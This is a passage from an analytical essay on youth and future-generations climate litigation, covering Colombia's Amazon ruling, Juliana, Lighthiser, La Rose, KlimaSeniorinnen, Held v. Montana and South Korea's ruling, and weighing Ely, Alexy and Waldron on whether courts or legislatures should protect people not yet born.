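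### The five orders

All the deadlines ran from the day the defendants received notice of the ruling.

| Who had to act | Deadline | What the Court ordered |
|---|---|---|
| The presidency and the ministries of environment and agriculture | 4 months | A short-, medium- and long-term action plan against Amazon deforestation and its effects on the climate |
| The presidency and the same two ministries | 5 months | An "intergenerational pact for the life of the Colombian Amazon", with measures to reduce deforestation to zero and cut greenhouse gas emissions |
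| All municipalities in the Colombian Amazon | 5 months | Updated land-use plans, each with a plan for zero deforestation and measurable strategies |
| The three regional environmental authorities, Corpoamazonia, CDA and Cormacarena | 5 months | Action plans against deforestation using police, judicial or administrative measures |
| All the defendants | 48 hours | More action against deforestation while they prepared the plans |

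The pact was the most unusual order. It required the government to write policy together with the young people who had sued, affected communities and scientists. The Court named no separate representative for people not yet born.

Four of the five orders required a plan. A judge can easily check whether a plan exists, but a municipality with an excellent plan may still lack the staff to stop ranchers from burning remote forest. The Court set a goal of zero deforestation but no schedule of yearly limits.

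### What the government delivered

The government consulted people but missed the deadlines. ESCR-Net (2019), relying on information from Dejusticia, reported that the environment ministry had held five workshops in the Amazon by July 2018 with the plaintiffs, local communities and officials. The last deadlines expired around September. On 29 November, more than seven months after the ruling, the president issued a directive assigning tasks to particular agencies. In January 2019 it was still unclear what the pact would cover and whether it would be binding.

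The municipalities depended on the environment ministry (Ministerio de Ambiente y Desarrollo Sostenible) for help with their land-use plans. The ministry published its guidance on the environmental rules those plans must respect, *Lineamientos para la actualización de las determinantes ambientales* (2019), only after the municipalities' deadline had passed.

Under Colombian law, the court that first heard a tutela supervises compliance, even if a higher court made the order. The Bogotá tribunal, which had refused the claim, was therefore in charge of enforcing the ruling. The tribunal can punish an official for contempt with a fine or up to six months' detention. On the first anniversary of the ruling, Dejusticia and the plaintiffs asked the tribunal to declare that the government had not complied. Contempt works best against one official who refuses to do one thing, and is much less useful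 when several agencies are each late with part of a joint plan and can blame one another.

### What happened to the forest

IDEAM's figures for the Colombian Amazon, rounded to the nearest thousand hectares, show how much forest the region lost each year:

| Year | Hectares lost |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 57,000 |
| 2016 | 70,000 |
| 2017 | 144,000 |
| 2018 (year of the ruling) | 138,000 |
| 2019 | 98,000 |
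| 2020 | 109,000 |
| 2021 | 113,000 |
| 2022 | 71,000 |
| 2023 | 44,000 |
| 2024 | 77,000 |
| 2025 | 78,000 |

The Colombian Amazon lost 77,805 hectares of forest in 2025, 681 more than the year before, according to the latest official figure, reported in El Espectador's *La deforestación en Colombia creció frente a 2024* (2026). Colombia missed its target of zero deforestation by 2020, and the region lost roughly another 380,000 hectares in the following five years.

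It is harder to tell whether the ruling helped. The 2025 loss was 46 per cent lower than in 2017, the last full year before the ruling, but 11 per cent higher than in 2016, the latest year the Court had considered. Losses jumped in 2017 after the government signed a peace agreement with the FARC guerrillas in November 2016. The FARC had restricted clearing in areas it controlled, and its withdrawal opened them to ranchers and land speculators. Some decline from the 2017 peak might have occurred without the lawsuit.

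The low figure for 2023 has other possible explanations. Susana Muhamad, then environment minister, credited the government's plan to contain deforestation and its work with communities, in a statement that Análisis Urbano reproduced. Observers in the region also pointed to a faction of former FARC fighters that had forbidden clearing in its territory and later relaxed the ban. Weather, cattle prices and illegal mining affect the figures too. The annual totals cannot isolate the ruling's effect because we don't know how much forest would have been lost without it. A better test would be whether the ruling led an agency to hire inspectors or a municipality to refuse a road, and whether less forest then disappeared there. Given the delays of 2018 and 2019, a large effect in the first years seems unlikely.

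### *Juliana*: a claim with no available remedy

The American case began in August 2015, when 21 people aged 19 or younger sued the federal government in Oregon. University College Cork's *Juliana v. US* lists an environmental group and "Future Generations" as further plaintiffs. James Hansen, a climate scientist and former director of a NASA institute, represented the future generations. Like the children's complaint in *Oposa*, this one was made on behalf of both the young and the unborn.

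The plaintiffs accused the government of permitting and promoting fossil fuels for decades while it knew the danger. They made four constitutional or related claims:

- It had deprived them of life, liberty and property without due process of law, by endangering the climate on which all three depend.
- It had denied them the equal protection of the laws, because earlier generations had enjoyed rights that it was now denying to them.
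- It had violated the Ninth Amendment, which preserves rights that the constitution does not list.
- It had breached the public trust doctrine, under which a government holds certain natural resources on behalf of the public.

The plaintiffs wanted a court order requiring a national plan to phase out fossil fuel emissions, so that the atmosphere would contain no more than 350 parts of carbon dioxide per million by 2100, down from about 400 in 2015. In 2016 the trial judge, Ann Aiken, refused to dismiss the case and, drawing on *Oposa*, recognised a right to a climate system capable of sustaining human life. The government then tried repeatedly to stop the trial, and the dispute reached the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, before any trial was held.

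### The decision of January 2020

To have standing in a United States federal court, a plaintiff must show that she has suffered a concrete injury, that the defendant's conduct caused it, and that the court can relieve it by an order within its power. Lawyers call the third requirement redressability. On 17 January 2020 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled two to one that the *Juliana* plaintiffs had met the first two requirements but not the third.

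The majority, in an opinion by Judge Andrew Hurwitz, found that two plaintiffs had suffered concrete injuries even though climate change affects everybody. One had left her home because of water shortages, and another had repeatedly fled flooding. The majority also found enough evidence for a trial on whether federal subsidies, leases and permits had contributed substantially to those injuries, since the United States had produced more than a quarter of the world's emissions since 1850.

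On redressability, the majority asked whether the order would be likely to reduce the injuries and whether a court had the power to make it. It doubted that the plaintiffs could show the first. A declaration that the government had violated the constitution would not cut emissions by itself, and the plaintiffs' own experts had said that ending federal support for fossil fuels would not be enough without transforming the energy system. But the majority assumed for the sake of argument that an order could help, and decided the case on the question of the court's power.

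The majority reasoned that a judge who ordered a plan would have to decide whether the government's response was adequate. That would mean choosing how fast to cut emissions, how much to spend on adaptation and how to treat competing needs, and a court might have to supervise those choices for decades. The majority found no legal standard in the constitution for making them. It relied on a 2019 Supreme Court decision that federal judges could not police electoral maps drawn for party advantage, because they had no manageable standard for deciding how much partisanship was too much. With evident reluctance, it told the plaintiffs to take their case to the elected branches or the voters.

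Judge Josephine Staton dissented, comparing the government to one that sees an asteroid approaching and shuts down the country's only defences. She argued that the constitution does not allow the government to bring about the nation's destruction, and connected this principle with the preamble's promise to secure liberty for "our Posterity". Her standard was narrower than a general right to a good environment, because a court would have to ask whether the government was helping to push the country past a point of no return.

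In her dissent in *Juliana v. United States* (2020), Judge Josephine Staton answered both parts of the majority's argument that courts could not redress the plaintiffs' injuries. She argued that a remedy need not solve the whole problem, because in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) the Supreme Court had let a state sue over vehicle emissions on the basis that regulation would slow warming somewhat. Even delaying the damage would be worthwhile, since it becomes irreversible. She also argued that courts could supervise a remedy, as federal judges had overseen school desegregation for decades after *Brown v. Board of Education*, despite the difficulty and local resistance. Judges could require a plan and leave its details to experts and agencies.

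Staton is more persuasive than the majority on partial relief, a point the majority was willing to assume. Her comparison with school desegregation is weaker. A judge could tell when a school system was no longer segregated, but it is harder to tell when a country's energy policy has stopped endangering its survival, because the answer depends partly on what other countries emit. A judge could measure progress against the target of 350 parts per million, but the United States cannot reach it alone. The Colombian orders support the majority's worry about long supervision, although they also show that a court can demand a plan without writing it.

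### The narrowed complaint

To meet the objection, the plaintiffs dropped their request for a national plan and asked mainly for a declaration that the national energy system violated their rights. Aiken allowed the change on 1 June 2023. She thought such a declaration would be significant relief in itself, and the plaintiffs cited a 2021 Supreme Court decision holding that partial relief can satisfy the redressability requirement.

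The Ninth Circuit ended the case on 1 May 2024. It issued a writ of mandamus, an order from a higher court to a lower one, directing Aiken to dismiss the suit with no further chance to amend it. The judges said their 2020 ruling had already required dismissal. They also held that the 2021 decision did not change the law on relief against future harm.

In December 2024 the plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to hear their case, or at least to wait for its decision in another case about whether a declaration can redress an injury. The Court refused to hear the case on 24 March 2025, without endorsing or rejecting the Ninth Circuit's reasoning. Three months later, in *Gutierrez v. Saenz*, it allowed a Texas prisoner to seek a declaration about access to DNA testing even though the prosecutor might still refuse the test. That ruling might have helped the *Juliana* plaintiffs a little, but it is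 far easier to show how a declaration could lead to a result when it removes one prosecutor's legal excuse than when it concerns a national energy system.

### *Lighthiser v. Trump*

In the next federal suit, twenty-two young people challenged three executive orders from 2025 in which President Trump declared an energy emergency and encouraged oil, gas and coal production. Our Children's Trust, the Oregon law firm behind *Juliana*, represented them. The plaintiffs asked the courts to block the orders and the measures that carried them out. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Lighthiser v. Trump* (2026), they argued that the orders violated their rights to life and liberty and that the government had exceeded its legal powers, including by ending the National Climate Assessment, a federal report on climate change.

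The trial judge in Montana accepted that the executive orders contributed to the plaintiffs' injuries but dismissed the case for lack of standing. He did so "reluctantly", according to Drew (2026) in *Federal Court Dismisses Youth Climate Lawsuit Challenging Trump Executive Orders*.

On 2 June 2026 a Ninth Circuit panel unanimously affirmed the dismissal on grounds of causation and redressability. It wrote that the plaintiffs "can only speculate" that the executive orders caused the many agency actions they complained of (quoted in Bloomberg Government, *Trump Defeats Youth in Climate Change Suit on Energy Policy*, 2026). It also found that the relief they wanted was beyond the court's constitutional powers (Law360, *9th Circuit Affirms Lack Of Standing In Youths’ Climate Change Suit*, 2026). The panel did not decide whether the orders were constitutional. It also chose not to publish its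 opinion as precedent, so the opinion does not bind judges in later cases.

The plaintiffs had asked for a rehearing before a larger group of the court's judges. On 10 August the same panel refused, and no active judge called for a vote on the request, according to Clark (2026), in *Appeals court rejects youth-led challenge of Trump energy orders*. This decision, narrower than some headlines suggested, left the June ruling in place and added no new reasoning.

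*Lighthiser* leaves young plaintiffs in federal court with a difficult choice between broad and narrow claims. *Juliana* covered decades of federal policy, which made causation plausible but required an enormous remedy. The plaintiffs in *Lighthiser* challenged less and lost on causation as well. Our Children's Trust argues in *Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals Dismisses the Case* (2026) that plaintiffs must now challenge agency actions one at a time. A court can cancel a single coal lease, but the government can answer that one lease makes almost no difference to the climate. State courts can be more open to such cases because they apply their own constitutions and rules on standing. Our Children's Trust won *Held v. Montana* in 2023 under a state constitution that expressly guarantees a clean and healthful environment.

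### The Canadian trial

Young plaintiffs in Canada have obtained the trial that the *Juliana* plaintiffs never had. *La Rose v. His Majesty the King* opened in the Federal Court in Vancouver on 26 October 2026. The 15 plaintiffs were between 10 and 19 when they filed the case in 2019 (Savard, 2026, *La Rose Heads to Trial*). A judge dismissed the case in 2020 as unsuitable for a court, but an appeal court revived part of it in 2023.

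That part relies on section 7 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which protects life, liberty and security of the person. The plaintiffs say that federal policy has allowed dangerous emissions through subsidies, project approvals and missed targets. They describe asthma worsened by wildfire smoke, displacement by floods and the loss of cultural ties to land. Because these are injuries to living people, the judge does not have to decide whether the unborn have rights.

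The plaintiffs want the kind of remedy that the Ninth Circuit refused. *La Rose v. His Majesty the King* (Our Children's Trust, 2026), a press kit from the plaintiffs' side, lists three requests: a declaration that the government has violated section 7, an order to develop and carry out a science-based plan to cut emissions, and continued supervision by the court. Canadian law gives some support for the third. In 2003 the Supreme Court of Canada narrowly upheld a judge who had required officials to report to him on the building of French-language schools. But those officials had only a few schools to build, while an energy transition would take decades.

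The government says climate policy is a political matter and Canada has little power over the climate on its own. Its first witness, the economist David Anthoff, testified that Canada produces about 1.4 per cent of global emissions, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Environmental economist tells trial Canada has limited power to alter climate change* (2026). He said other countries would determine most of the warming Canada experiences, but he rejected the conclusion that Canadian action is futile. His evidence is therefore more about how much a court order could achieve than whether it could achieve anything. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Catherine Boies Parker, had already told the court in her opening statement that Canada could still make climate change better or worse, according to paNOW's *Youth-led climate trial begins in federal court in Vancouver* (2026). The German judges rejected an argument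 similar to the government's in 2021.

The largest legal question is whether section 7 only stops the government from harming people or also requires it to protect them. Canada's Supreme Court has left open the possibility of a duty to protect, and Justice Fothergill of the Federal Court wrote in June 2026 that the impact "may be profound" if the plaintiffs succeed on this point. The plaintiffs have partly avoided the problem by also challenging government actions, such as approving pipelines. A judge could accept that part of the case and issue only a declaration, leaving the government to choose its response. The witnesses have finished testifying, and Klein (2026), in *La Rose v His Majesty the King*, expects closing arguments in February 2027 and a decision later that year.

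## Should courts or legislatures speak for the future?

In *Juliana*, the Ninth Circuit left the young plaintiffs' claims to the voters, and those plaintiffs are now old enough to vote. But people born in 2080 will never have a vote on the emissions of the 2020s, which is the main reason lawyers give for letting judges speak for them. Opponents answer that nobody chose judges for this work, and that the decisions should be made by the people who will have to pay for them.

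### Judges as protectors of people without a vote

John Hart Ely, an American constitutional scholar, set out the theory behind most arguments for the courts in *Democracy and Distrust* (1980). He wanted to explain how unelected judges could strike down laws without replacing the majority's values with their own. He argued that they should step in only when the political process has broken down. This happens when people in power block others from replacing them, or when representatives keep disadvantaging a minority out of hostility or "a prejudiced refusal to recognize commonalities of interest". He thought judges suited this task because they are outsiders who worry little about staying in office.

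Kuh (2019), in *The Legitimacy of Judicial Climate Engagement*, extends Ely's theory to children and future generations. Her closest precedent is his treatment of people who live out of state. The US Supreme Court stops states from discriminating against these outsiders, who cannot vote there. Once a state must treat outsiders and residents alike, the residents' votes protect both, which Ely called virtual representation.

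The comparison is more useful for identifying the problem than for solving it. A judge can tell a state to charge outsiders the same tax as residents, but no such rule links today's voters to people born after they die. The judge therefore has to decide what those people are owed, which is the kind of choice Ely wanted to keep away from judges. His second type of breakdown also involves prejudice, while voters who ignore the year 2100 are mostly short-sighted. Kuh argues, however, that short-sightedness blocks cooperation between generations just as prejudice does.

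Kuh is more convincing on age. In 1976 the Supreme Court refused to give older people special protection because everyone who lives a normal lifespan becomes old. Legislators have also all been young. But no legislator today has belonged, or will belong, to the generation born in 2100. American courts have still declined to treat future generations as a protected class. Judge Aiken, who was sympathetic to the *Juliana* plaintiffs, refused in 2018 because the government would then need a special justification even for building a senior centre before a playground. Kuh would limit the argument to climate change, where the harm is unusually severe and hard to reverse. That limit answers Aiken's objection, but people would soon make similar claims about nuclear waste and the extinction of species.

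Germany's Constitutional Court made a simpler version of the argument in *Neubauer*, saying that politics organised around election cycles risks responding too slowly to long-term ecological problems and that future generations have no voice in today's decisions. The judges used this to explain why the constitution binds parliament to protect the environment, but it does not establish that judges take a longer view than politicians.

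Kuh looks for evidence of that in American state courts. In 2013 Pennsylvania's Supreme Court struck down a law that would have forced communities to accept gas drilling. The lead opinion warned of an "inevitable bias toward present consumption", made worse by limited terms of office. In 1999 Montana's Supreme Court refused to let a proposed gold mine rely on an exemption from water-quality rules. But voters in both states elect their supreme court judges, so these decisions cannot show that freedom from elections made the difference. Both courts were applying constitutional clauses that mention later generations, and those clauses may better explain the decisions.

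Courts have an advantage in testing expert evidence, however judges are chosen. Expert witnesses testify under oath, and the other side can question their methods and funding. Kuh recounts a 2007 Vermont case in which a climate sceptic reportedly withdrew as the car industry's expert when he faced having to name his funders. But the US Supreme Court pointed out in 2011 that judges cannot commission studies or consult widely, and depend on the evidence the parties present. Courts are therefore better suited to exposing false claims about warming than to choosing between policies such as a carbon tax and a ban on gas boilers.

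### Representation by argument

The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy goes further than Ely and claims that a constitutional court itself represents the people. In *Constitutional Rights, Democracy, and Representation* (2014), he starts from the German constitution's principle that all state authority comes from the people. Judges who strike down a statute exercise state authority, so they too must represent the people in some way. Parliament represents them through elections and debate, while a court does so mainly through its arguments. For a court to represent the people this way, its arguments must be sound, and enough reasonable people must accept them for that reason, at least in the long run.

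Mattias Kumm, another legal scholar, objected that a council of "justice-seeking hereditary philosopher kings" could meet this test. Alexy conceded that judges also need an indirect link to voters, such as appointment by elected politicians. He also limits judges' power by leaving parliament to decide questions on which the considerations on both sides weigh equally or the facts are uncertain. The German judges did something similar when they declined to treat the carbon budget as an exact legal limit.

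Alexy was writing about citizens, and his theory is hard to apply to future generations. A judge can argue for people who are absent and cannot vote, but the unborn cannot meet his second condition because they cannot yet accept or reject an argument. By the time they can, the emissions will already be in the atmosphere. If living people accept the argument in their place, the court represents what living people think they owe to future generations, which an elected parliament can also represent.

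Buriticá-Arango and Gaviria-Mira (2023), in *Argumentative Representation and Democracy*, object that Alexy never explains when judges tend to reach better decisions than parliaments. A defender of Alexy could answer that judges do better where elections reward delay. But that answer relies on Ely's diagnosis of a faulty political process, and representation by argument adds little to it.

### Waldron's case for legislatures

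The best-known argument for legislatures is the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006). Waldron assumes a society with reasonably fair elections, working courts and citizens who take rights seriously but disagree about what those rights require. He sees no reason to think that judges in such a society protect rights better than legislators do, and he argues that legal debates about precedent and wording can distract from the moral question.

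His second argument is about fairness. Someone who loses a vote in parliament can be told that her representative's vote counted equally with the others, but a person who loses in the US Supreme Court can fairly ask why nine judges should decide, and why five of them should outvote four. Majority voting treats people who have a right to take part as equals, but judges have no such right of their own because they "do not represent anybody."

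This applies especially to the unborn, who can neither authorise nor dismiss a judge. But they have no such power over legislators either, so the two institutions are equal on this measure, and Waldron himself says that legitimacy is partly comparative. Legislators' advantage is that they answer to living people, many of whom care about their grandchildren.

Waldron's argument covers only statutes. He notes that almost everyone accepts that courts may hold officials to the law, though he leaves open how far his argument might apply to such cases. The argument largely doesn't cover *Oposa*, which concerned logging permits, or the Colombian case, which concerned a failure to stop deforestation. It does cover *Neubauer*, because the judges found fault with an act of parliament.

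Defenders of the courts can also deny that Waldron's assumptions hold. If a political system shuts out the people whom a policy will hurt most, its elections may not be fair enough to meet them. A follower of Waldron could reply that every legislature in history has excluded the unborn, so by this objection his theory would apply to no democracy. That reply is fair on most issues, but it is weaker when the worst effects of a decision will arrive after today's voters have died, because the case for majority voting depends on giving an equal say to those whose rights are at stake.

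Waldron allows an exception for isolated minorities who suffer from prejudice. Even then, he argues, courts help only if judges sympathise with the minority more than voters do. Germany's experience in 2021 counts against assuming that judges sympathise more with future generations, because voters' concern about the climate helped push parliament further than the judges had required.

Fallon (2008), in *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review*, accepts for the sake of argument that courts may be no better than legislatures at defining rights. He would still give both a veto over laws that might violate fundamental rights, because two checks prevent more violations than one. A veto works well against a law that harms people but less well against a law that is too weak to prevent harm, since striking down a weak climate law may leave the country with no climate law at all.

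### Conflicting interests and living taxpayers

Even a judge who cared only about later generations would have to decide what is good for them. They would benefit from less warming, but also from less public debt and the wealth created by economic growth. The German Constitutional Court has ruled on both sides of this conflict. In November 2023, two and a half years after *Neubauer*, its other senate stopped the government from moving €60 billion in unused pandemic borrowing to a climate fund because the transfer broke the constitution's debt limit. Politicians often defend that limit as fair to the young. Both rulings can be correct readings of the constitution, but they show that "the interests of future generations" do not determine a single policy. In the Philippines, Justice Leonen similarly questioned whether anyone can know what later people will want.

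Climate policy also divides costs among people alive now. A fuel tax falls hardest on commuters without a train, and a coal phase-out falls hardest on mining towns. When the Alaskan village of Kivalina sued energy companies over the cost of moving away from the rising sea, a federal judge said that elected politicians should allocate the fault and cost of global warming. Kuh replies that such suits rest on ordinary injury law, which a legislature can change at any time. That reply does not cover constitutional rulings, which later voters may need a supermajority to overturn.

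Supporters of the courts reply that emissions also constrain later voters, who cannot undo them by changing the law. This was the central idea of the German ruling, and it is a strong reason to limit irreversible damage. It gives judges much less reason to choose the policies for doing so, because a later parliament can replace a bad tax.

### *KlimaSeniorinnen* and Judge Eicke

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg considered these arguments in *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland*, decided on 9 April 2024. Four women and an association of older Swiss women complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. Two Swiss courts had already rejected the case as a matter for politics, according to Eckes, a professor of European law. The European Court, which applies the European Convention on Human Rights, held that the four women had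 not suffered enough individually to bring a claim. It allowed the association to act for its members but kept its general ban on suits brought purely in the public interest.

The judges found by sixteen votes to one that Switzerland had violated Article 8 of the Convention, which protects private and family life. They also found unanimously that the Swiss courts had violated the right of access to a court, according to the Court's press release, *Violations of the European Convention for failing to implement sufficient measures* (2024).

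The majority accepted that states owe duties under the Convention only to people now alive. But it noted that future generations will probably carry an increasingly heavy burden and cannot take part in today's decisions. *Future Generations Litigation and Transformative Changes in Environmental Governance* (Pedersen and Sulyok, 2024) points out that the Court gave future generations no right of representation, yet used their "distinct representational disadvantage" to help define what states must do. To avoid placing a disproportionate burden on future generations, a state must act at once and set interim targets on the way to net zero emissions. Bähr (2025), the association's lawyer, reads the judgment as also requiring a national carbon budget and some account of emissions from imported goods. States keep wide discretion over how they reach their targets. The Court said that courts complement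 democratic decisions, and that democracy means more than the will of the majority.

Tim Eicke, the British judge, cast the only vote against the Article 8 finding. He agreed that the Swiss courts should have examined the complaint properly, but thought the majority had exceeded the permissible limits of interpretation by creating a right to protection from climate change that appears nowhere in the Convention. The member states had never agreed to add an environmental right. Eicke also feared that the ruling would raise false hopes that the courts could provide a solution, and that litigation would take up time that governments needed for climate policy.

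His objection is strongest where the majority relied on the interests of future generations. The association's members were on average over seventy, so few of them will benefit much from net zero in 2050. The Court said that only living people hold Convention rights, but it interpreted those rights in a way that mainly helps people born later. The majority could reply that a half-finished transition protects nobody, and that a state cannot protect today's residents from worsening heat without a credible plan. That reply supports a duty to plan, but it is a weaker reason for letting fairness to future generations determine how fast the transition happens.

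In June 2021 Swiss voters narrowly rejected a stricter carbon dioxide law in a referendum, and two years later they approved a law committing the country to net zero by 2050. The Strasbourg court was therefore asking for more than voters had accepted in 2021, but it was also partly holding Switzerland to a goal they had chosen in 2023. In June 2024 both chambers of the Swiss parliament declared that the country had already done enough to comply with the court's judgment. The case note *Climate protection obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights* describes the government's report on its compliance as contested. The Committee of Ministers, in which governments supervise each other's compliance, took up the matter in March 2025, so the force of the judgment now depends partly on politicians.

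### Did the people give courts this task?

Judges accused of imposing their own values can reply that the people wrote future generations into the constitution and that courts are enforcing what the people decided. Renan Araújo and Leonie Koessler counted references to future generations in 81 of the world's 196 constitutions in 2021, or 41 per cent. Their count includes preambles as well as rights, so it does not measure enforcement. Pedersen and Sulyok add that the clauses cover public finances and political rights as well as the environment, which again raises the conflict between debt and warming.

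Waldron had considered this kind of answer and argued that a bill of rights names the subject of a disagreement without settling it, so the question of who decides remains. He also rejected the comparison with Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely. He wrote that binding yourself makes sense as protection against a temporary weakness, but not against an honest change of mind.

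The Ulysses comparison fits future generations better than it fits most rights. Voters who want a stable climate but keep putting off the sacrifices it requires resemble someone who knows he will be tempted. Still, a constitutional promise to protect later generations does not settle whether to cut emissions by 55 or 65 per cent. The clauses that make such promises also differ in the role they give judges. Germany's Article 20a provides for protection by the courts as well as by legislation, but it gives nobody a personal right to sue.

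Montana is a better test because its constitution is much more explicit. Besides guaranteeing a clean and healthful environment, it requires the state to maintain one "for present and future generations". In *Held v. Montana*, sixteen young people challenged a law that barred state agencies from considering greenhouse gas emissions when reviewing projects such as mines and power stations. They won at trial in August 2023, and Montana's Supreme Court upheld the ruling six to one in December 2024. The judges relied on a written right and on injuries to living plaintiffs, and they left the state's energy policy to the legislature.

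Montana's voters approved that constitution in 1972 by about 2,500 votes out of 230,000. Few of today's voters took part. On Waldron's view, a narrow majority from half a century ago has no better claim to settle climate policy than the legislators Montanans elect now. The response is that those legislators can propose an amendment, and the clause remains in place.

Lawmakers responded to the ruling with ordinary laws. In 2025 the legislature allowed agencies to assess some emissions from fossil fuel projects, limited what the assessments could cover, and confirmed that agencies could not refuse a permit because of what an assessment found. Another law stopped the state from setting air-quality standards stricter than the federal ones. The young people had won the right to have emissions assessed, but lawmakers made sure the assessments would have little effect. The judges had good authority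 to rule because the clause was explicit, but the elected branches still did not share their aims.

### Requiring a plan but leaving its content to lawmakers

Many judges take a middle position, requiring the government to make a plan, consider the long term and give reasons, but leaving the content of the plan to elected politicians. This answers part of Waldron's objection, because lawmakers still choose the targets and divide the costs. It also fits Ely's view, because the judges are correcting the process.

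The difficulty is deciding how much a judge should demand of the plan. *Foster*, a 2015 Washington State case described in *Intergenerational Equity* (Wewerinke-Singh and Mead, 2025), is at the lenient extreme. The court found that the state had a duty to protect the air for future generations and was meeting it simply by starting to write climate rules. A government could satisfy that test for years without cutting emissions. A judge who wants more has to say what makes a plan adequate, which is a policy judgment. *Judging without railings* (Davies and Henderson, 2023) examines judges who turn to procedural review in climate cases to avoid such judgments, and argues that they still have to make them.

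The two advisory opinions of 2025 leave this difficulty to national courts. The International Court of Justice treated fairness between generations as a guide to interpreting states' existing duties, and the due regard it asked for resembles a duty to consider and give reasons. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights had gone further three weeks earlier. It recognised a right to a healthy climate, with a collective side that protects present and future generations, and called for broad rules on who may sue. Neither opinion specifies how much warming or debt one generation may leave to the next.

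South Korea's Constitutional Court came close to a pure middle position on 29 August 2024, when it ruled on four complaints, including one from more than sixty young children and a fetus of about twenty weeks, nicknamed Woodpecker. The country's climate law required carbon neutrality by 2050 and an emissions cut of at least 35 per cent from the 2018 level by 2030, which the government had raised to 40 per cent. It set no targets for 2031 to 2049. The judges unanimously held that this gap violated the constitution. They reasoned that future generations will suffer more from climate change but have little influence on today's politics, so lawmakers must set the long-term path themselves.

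The Court left the 2030 target in place. Five of the nine judges found fault with how the government had calculated its path to 2030, but striking it down required six votes. The National Assembly had until 28 February 2026 to set targets for the years after 2030, and the judges did not prescribe a percentage.

In November 2025, before the Assembly had amended the law, the government announced that it would cut emissions by between 53 and 61 per cent by 2035. A 53 per cent cut would put emissions on a straight line from the 2018 level to zero in 2050, and a 61 per cent cut would leave them about a sixth lower in 2035. A range this wide makes it hard for a steel company to plan, although planning was much of the reason for demanding targets.

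The sanction for missing the deadline was also weak. The Court kept the faulty provision in force only until the Assembly replaced it or the date passed, and that provision also contained the 2030 target. If lawmakers failed to set later targets in time, the 2030 target would lapse. A court that wants to avoid this has to write interim targets itself, which means making choices that, under the middle position, belong to lawmakers.
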